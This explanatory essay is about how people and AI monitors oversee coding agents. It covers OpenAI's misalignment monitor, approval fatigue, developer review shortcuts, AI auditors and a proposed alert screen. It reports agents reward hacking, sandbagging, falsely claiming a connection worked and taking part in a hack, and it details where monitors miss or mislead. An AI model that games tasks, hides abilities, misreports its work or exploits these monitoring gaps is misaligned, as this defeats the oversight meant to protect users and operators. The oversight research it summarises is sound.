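OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its staff use. In March 2026, *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reported that the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking had reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions, rating the severity of each within 30 minutes of its end. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, about 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate alerts in five months, and no real conversation had reached the highest level. OpenAI's safety oversight and security teams reviewed the moderate alerts, many of which came from the company's deliberate tests of the system.

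If there were 20 million sessions, about one in 20,000 led to a moderate alert, or roughly seven alerts a day. At that volume, a reviewer can spend far longer on each alert than the forty seconds a fraud analyst has for an order. The harder problem is finding out what happened in a long session. The counts also don't show how many of the alerts outside the tests were real problems, so the base rate is unknown. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but that comparison can't detect problems that both the monitor and the employees missed.

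By October 2026, there were more automated steps before a person saw anything. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers that come before human responders: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews the session, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. An error in an early layer could therefore affect what the responders see.

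OpenAI also monitors agents that other companies build on its models. Its documentation for those companies, *Misalignment monitoring*, says that a flag means the agent's actions need review, but does not establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions or that the user broke a rule. The monitor runs in parallel with the agent, so an action may be complete before the alert arrives, and stopping the agent does not undo it.

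The alert contains little beyond an identification number, which the company's software uses to look up the category of concern, the request and response involved, and whether OpenAI registered a block. The category may be missing, and there is no transcript. A registered block doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped, and in some setups the monitor sends alerts without stopping the agent. OpenAI therefore tells companies to keep their own records and have the responsible person compare the agent's actions with the intended work.

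The engineer also has different choices from someone reviewing a post, who can release, block or escalate it. She has to decide whether to reverse the deletion and, separately, whether to let an agent continue the job. OpenAI provides no general way to resume a conversation that its monitor has stopped, so continuing the job usually means starting a new conversation.

### Asking permission before each action

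A company can avoid late alerts by making the agent ask permission before it acts. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 percent.

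A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are careless. If 97 percent of commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of commands. Anthropic thinks most of the requests were for safe, routine commands. The rate also does not show how long anyone looked at a request.

A test with commands known to be dangerous is better evidence. The software blog Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 percent, while an automated classifier caught 937, or 89 percent. People blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

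That drop could mean that reviewers became more willing to approve commands in general, got worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, or both. We can't tell which without knowing the share of safe commands they blocked at each stage. Anthropic also used the results to justify making automatic review the default for many customers, so it had an interest in the outcome. Even so, a reviewer who misses 95 percent of dangerous commands late in a session provides little protection.

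Users rejected plans much more often, 39 percent of the time. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. That is plausible, although people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Reading the plan would not have helped with the deleted accounts, because a plan to delete old test accounts matches the instruction exactly and the mistake appears only in the command that selects the accounts.

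### What developers read and what they skip

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Nearly all used agents several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

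The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could do, agreeing on a plan with it, and dividing the work into small tasks. Once it was running, they rarely watched, and most never chose to read its reasoning. Some looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. They did most of their checking afterward, by looking at the changed code, test results and summaries.

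How much they read depended on the job. One developer approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Several found agents' code harder to review than their own because they had not written it and there was so much of it. Each time the agent fixed something, they also had to review the code again, since it might have changed other parts. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used to cope:

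| Shortcut | Why developers used it | How it could fail with the deleted accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the plan as a record of the work | A plan is quicker to read than code | The plan covers only test accounts, but the command deletes others |
| Treating passing tests as proof | Test results are easier to review than code | The website still works, so its tests pass |
| Skimming summaries and selected parts of the output | There is too much to read | The agent's summary describes all 412 as test accounts |
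| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer can't judge the work | An engineer new to the database may not know how it marks test accounts |

One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. As with two human reviewers, agreement helps less if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

The interviews show that experienced developers use these shortcuts, but not how often, or how many errors the shortcuts let through. The participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to skip live monitoring. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary because the work is too fast and complex to follow in full. If they are right, telling reviewers to read everything is unlikely to work, and it makes more sense to have something else search the record for them.

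### AI systems that read the record first

After the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a group of AI agents, METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), METR's investigators spent roughly $400,000 on having other AI agents do much of the reading. The investigators warned that these agents may have made errors that nobody caught, and found that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In the deletion example, an AI reader with this habit might simply repeat the agent's claim that it had removed 412 test accounts.

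Hall and Thompson measured how well AI auditors detect misbehavior in agent logs that people had labeled for METR. When they allowed the auditors to flag 5 percent of harmless logs, the best ones caught nearly all the *reward hacking* (cheating to score well on a task) and around 80 percent of the *sandbagging* (hiding an ability). Most of the sandbagging came from models that researchers had instructed to sabotage tasks, so sandbagging without such instructions may be harder or easier to catch.

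A 5 percent false-alarm rate is far too high for a large company, because it would produce a million false alarms in 20 million harmless sessions. OpenAI's 1,000 or so moderate alerts would be 0.005 percent of those sessions, so its false-alarm rate at that level must be at least a thousand times lower. Lowering the rate also means missing more misbehavior, and results at 5 percent don't show how much more. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but not yet for work that requires catching nearly every case.

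Another approach is to have the AI point to the few decisions a person should check and the evidence for each. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that organizes an agent's record to support this. A program that uses no language model divides the record into pieces and keeps the location of each. It then groups the pieces by what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported. For a finished code repository, it groups conditions, operations and results instead. A language model then reads the organized record and identifies the decisions the user should verify.

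The researchers tested eight language models with and without the tool. One set of tests used 100 real coding sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did. The models saw only the record before the objection and had to find the decision that led to it. On average, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 51 percent of sessions with the raw record and 56 percent with the organized record. The best result was 61 percent. For the three models the researchers analyzed by record length, the organized record raised the average on the longest third of records from 42 to 53 percent.

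These sessions contain only problems that a user noticed. A customer account that disappeared without anyone objecting would not appear in them, so the results may overstate how well the models find mistakes that people overlook.

A second experiment is relevant to the developers' trust in passing tests. Sun and colleagues made 500 changes to working programs, each of which contradicted the program's documentation but still passed its existing tests. One change, for instance, made a program count similar answers as correct when the documentation required an exact match. Even with the tool, the best model scored only about 0.6 out of 1 for identifying the code responsible. Two other language models did the grading, so this score is less certain than the count of cited evidence.

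The researchers also added the tool to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, Codex had reported that a connection to an outside service worked when it had only reused an old response. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the tool and in none without it. Because there were only five cases and they were chosen, they can't establish a success rate.

People checked the labels in these tests, but the experiments measured how well AI monitors performed, not whether human reviewers make better decisions with the organized record. A reviewer might use the cited evidence to find an error quickly, or might assume that anything the AI didn't mention was fine. That assumption would often be wrong, because the best models missed the relevant evidence in about four sessions out of ten.

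### AI overseers that reject correct work

An organization may also have one AI review another's work. A second paper titled *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to the one on confidence scores, tested how an AI worker's account of its own checking affects an AI overseer. Five language models made 4,551 usable judgments on 19 tasks. In one task, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. An assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all three requirements or failed on price. The overseer also saw customer reviews, which always included the one that revealed the failure.

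The recommendation came either alone or with one of three accounts of the assistant's work: a four-step summary, a detailed walk through each requirement, or the detailed version plus an explicit claim to have rechecked the crucial requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, that claim was false. On average, overseers rejected at least 99 percent of wrong recommendations in all four conditions, and they nearly always named the requirement that the restaurant had failed to meet.

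However, the longer accounts made them reject more correct recommendations. The average share rose from 39 percent with no account to 60 percent with either detailed version. Three models accounted for most of the increase:

| AI overseer | Correct work rejected, no account | Correct work rejected, most elaborate account | Same account, with labeled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
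| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

The labels named the restaurant each review described. Without them, the overseers often could not connect a complaint about prices to a restaurant, and they gave this reason for about 60 percent of their mistaken rejections. With labels, that reason disappeared, but the three models still rejected more correct work as the accounts grew longer. In many of these cases, they assumed that a restaurant had failed a requirement because no review confirmed that it met it. Two Claude Opus models changed much less. Without labels, their rates of mistaken rejection rose from 22 to 30 percent and from 26 to 37 percent, and the trend was not statistically significant for either.

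Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the elaborate accounts raised the overseers' threshold for accepting a recommendation without making them worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. In the worst case, the verdict was still nearly useless. Suppose 10 percent of recommendations are wrong, and an overseer rejects all of those along with 96 percent of the correct ones. It then rejects 964 of every 1,000 recommendations, including the 100 wrong ones. Only 10.4 percent of the rejected recommendations are wrong, compared with 10 percent of all recommendations. Qwen's confidence scores did not help either, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected correct work and 94.9 when it accepted correct work.

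The researchers calculate that, if half the work is wrong, the detailed account is worth showing to the overseer only if a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 10 percent of the work is wrong and the overseer's error rates stay the same, a missed error must be about 135 times as bad, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct work to reject.

Explanations have tended to affect people in the opposite way from AI overseers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with factual questions, explanations made people accept more answers, right or wrong. One possible reason is that the AI overseers had instructions to verify every claim and read everything on the screen, so each extra claim gave them more to confirm, while people may take a long account as a sign that somebody has already checked. But nobody gave the restaurant tasks to people, so the difference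 could also come from the tasks or the instructions. It is still a reason to test the AI overseer and the human reviewer separately, because a long account could make the overseer raise false alarms and make the reviewer too ready to dismiss a real one.

### Reasons that did not drive the verdict

When an AI monitor flags an action, it may also list the factors behind its verdict. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested whether such factors influence the output. They gave eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families two kinds of artificial case. In one, the model used 18 facts about a client to match them with one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a user's message from 1 to 5. Each time, it also named three factors as the most influential.

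The researchers then changed the input and ran the model again, three times for each change:

- necessity of a factor = share of runs in which the output changes when only that factor changes
- sufficiency of a factor = share of runs in which the output stays the same when only that factor remains

For example, suppose a monitor rates a message 4 and cites a passage containing an attempt to bypass safety rules as a main reason. If the rating is still 4 in all three runs after the researchers delete that passage, the passage's necessity is 0.

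In 57.6 percent of the advisor cases and 25.8 percent of the risk ratings, the model left out at least one factor that scored higher on necessity than the weakest factor it named. For sufficiency, the figures were 58.1 and 8.9 percent. Models most often named attempts to bypass safety rules, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the ratings.

The two kinds of case are hard to compare. In the advisor cases, 15 facts always remained after the model had named three, so one of them could easily outscore the weakest of the three. A risky message contained only three or four risk factors, so usually one or none remained. A factor with a low necessity score may still have played a part. If a message contains two passages and each would earn a rating of 4 on its own, deleting either one doesn't change the rating.

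A monitor's stated reason is therefore a useful place to start, but a reviewer shouldn't stop there. If the engineer's alert is categorized as "destructive change", she should examine both the deletion and what else the agent did around the same time. Even if the deletion turns out to be harmless, the alert may still be right for another reason.

### What the engineer needs on the screen

When the alert arrives at 2:06, the company's software stops passing the agent's commands to the database. It uses the identification numbers in the alert to find the agent's instruction, the deletion command and the list of deleted accounts. By 2:08 it shows the engineer this:

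| Part of the screen | Contents |
|---|---|
| Action | Deleted 412 accounts at 2:02. Complete. Can be restored until 3:02. |
| Instruction | "Delete the test accounts created before June 1." |
| Rule | Agents must get approval before deleting a customer's account. |
| Evidence | 409 accounts have the database's test marker. 3 do not (links to each). |
| Not checked | Who owns the 3 accounts. What else the agent changed before 2:06. |
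| If nobody decides by 2:50 | Restore the 3 accounts, keep the agent stopped and call the senior engineer. |

This example is based on the research, but nobody has tested it. The reviewer can read it in about half a minute. It starts with what the agent did to the database, rather than the agent's own summary, because the summary repeats the agent's mistake. It includes both the instruction and the rule because an action can follow one and break the other. If the user had mistakenly told the agent to delete three customers, deleting them would have followed the instruction but still broken the rule.

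A fixed database query produces the two counts, so they don't depend on a language model's reading of the log. This works only because the company marks its test accounts. Without a marker, an AI system would have to find the doubtful accounts, and the screen should show a warning that the system may have missed some. The agent's reasoning is behind a link because the engineer doesn't need it to see that three accounts lack the marker, and a confident claim that the agent had verified every account might persuade her not to open them.

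She uses the list of things not checked to decide what to do next. She opens the three accounts and finds that Latest Fashions paid an invoice last week and that the other two have recent orders. She restores all three, then looks through the agent's other commands from that session and finds no further changes. She can see from the deletion command how the mistake happened, so she starts a new agent and instructs it to use the test marker. The alert was correct, but the deletion was an ordinary mistake, with no sign that the agent had meant to harm anyone.

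The same screen also has to make a false alarm easy to recognize. If all 412 accounts had the marker, the evidence line would show that, and she could leave the deletion in place after checking for other changes. Without that information, she would have to investigate every harmless deletion at length, and might start approving them without looking, as people did after many permission requests.

The default matters if she is in a meeting or handling another alert. Suppose permanently losing a customer's account is 100 times as bad as restoring a test account by mistake and having to delete it again. Restoring an unmarked account is then the better choice whenever the chance that it belongs to a customer is more than about 1 percent. The company can work this out in advance and let the software act at 2:50, which leaves 12 minutes to fix a failed restoration.

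Some actions need a different default. If an agent has emailed a confidential file to the wrong person, the file can't be taken back, so the software should immediately stop further messages and alert someone who can contact the recipient. If the agent is halfway through moving a live payment system to a new server, stopping it could do more damage than letting it finish. For such work, the company should decide in advance where the agent can safely stop and have a person available at each of those points.
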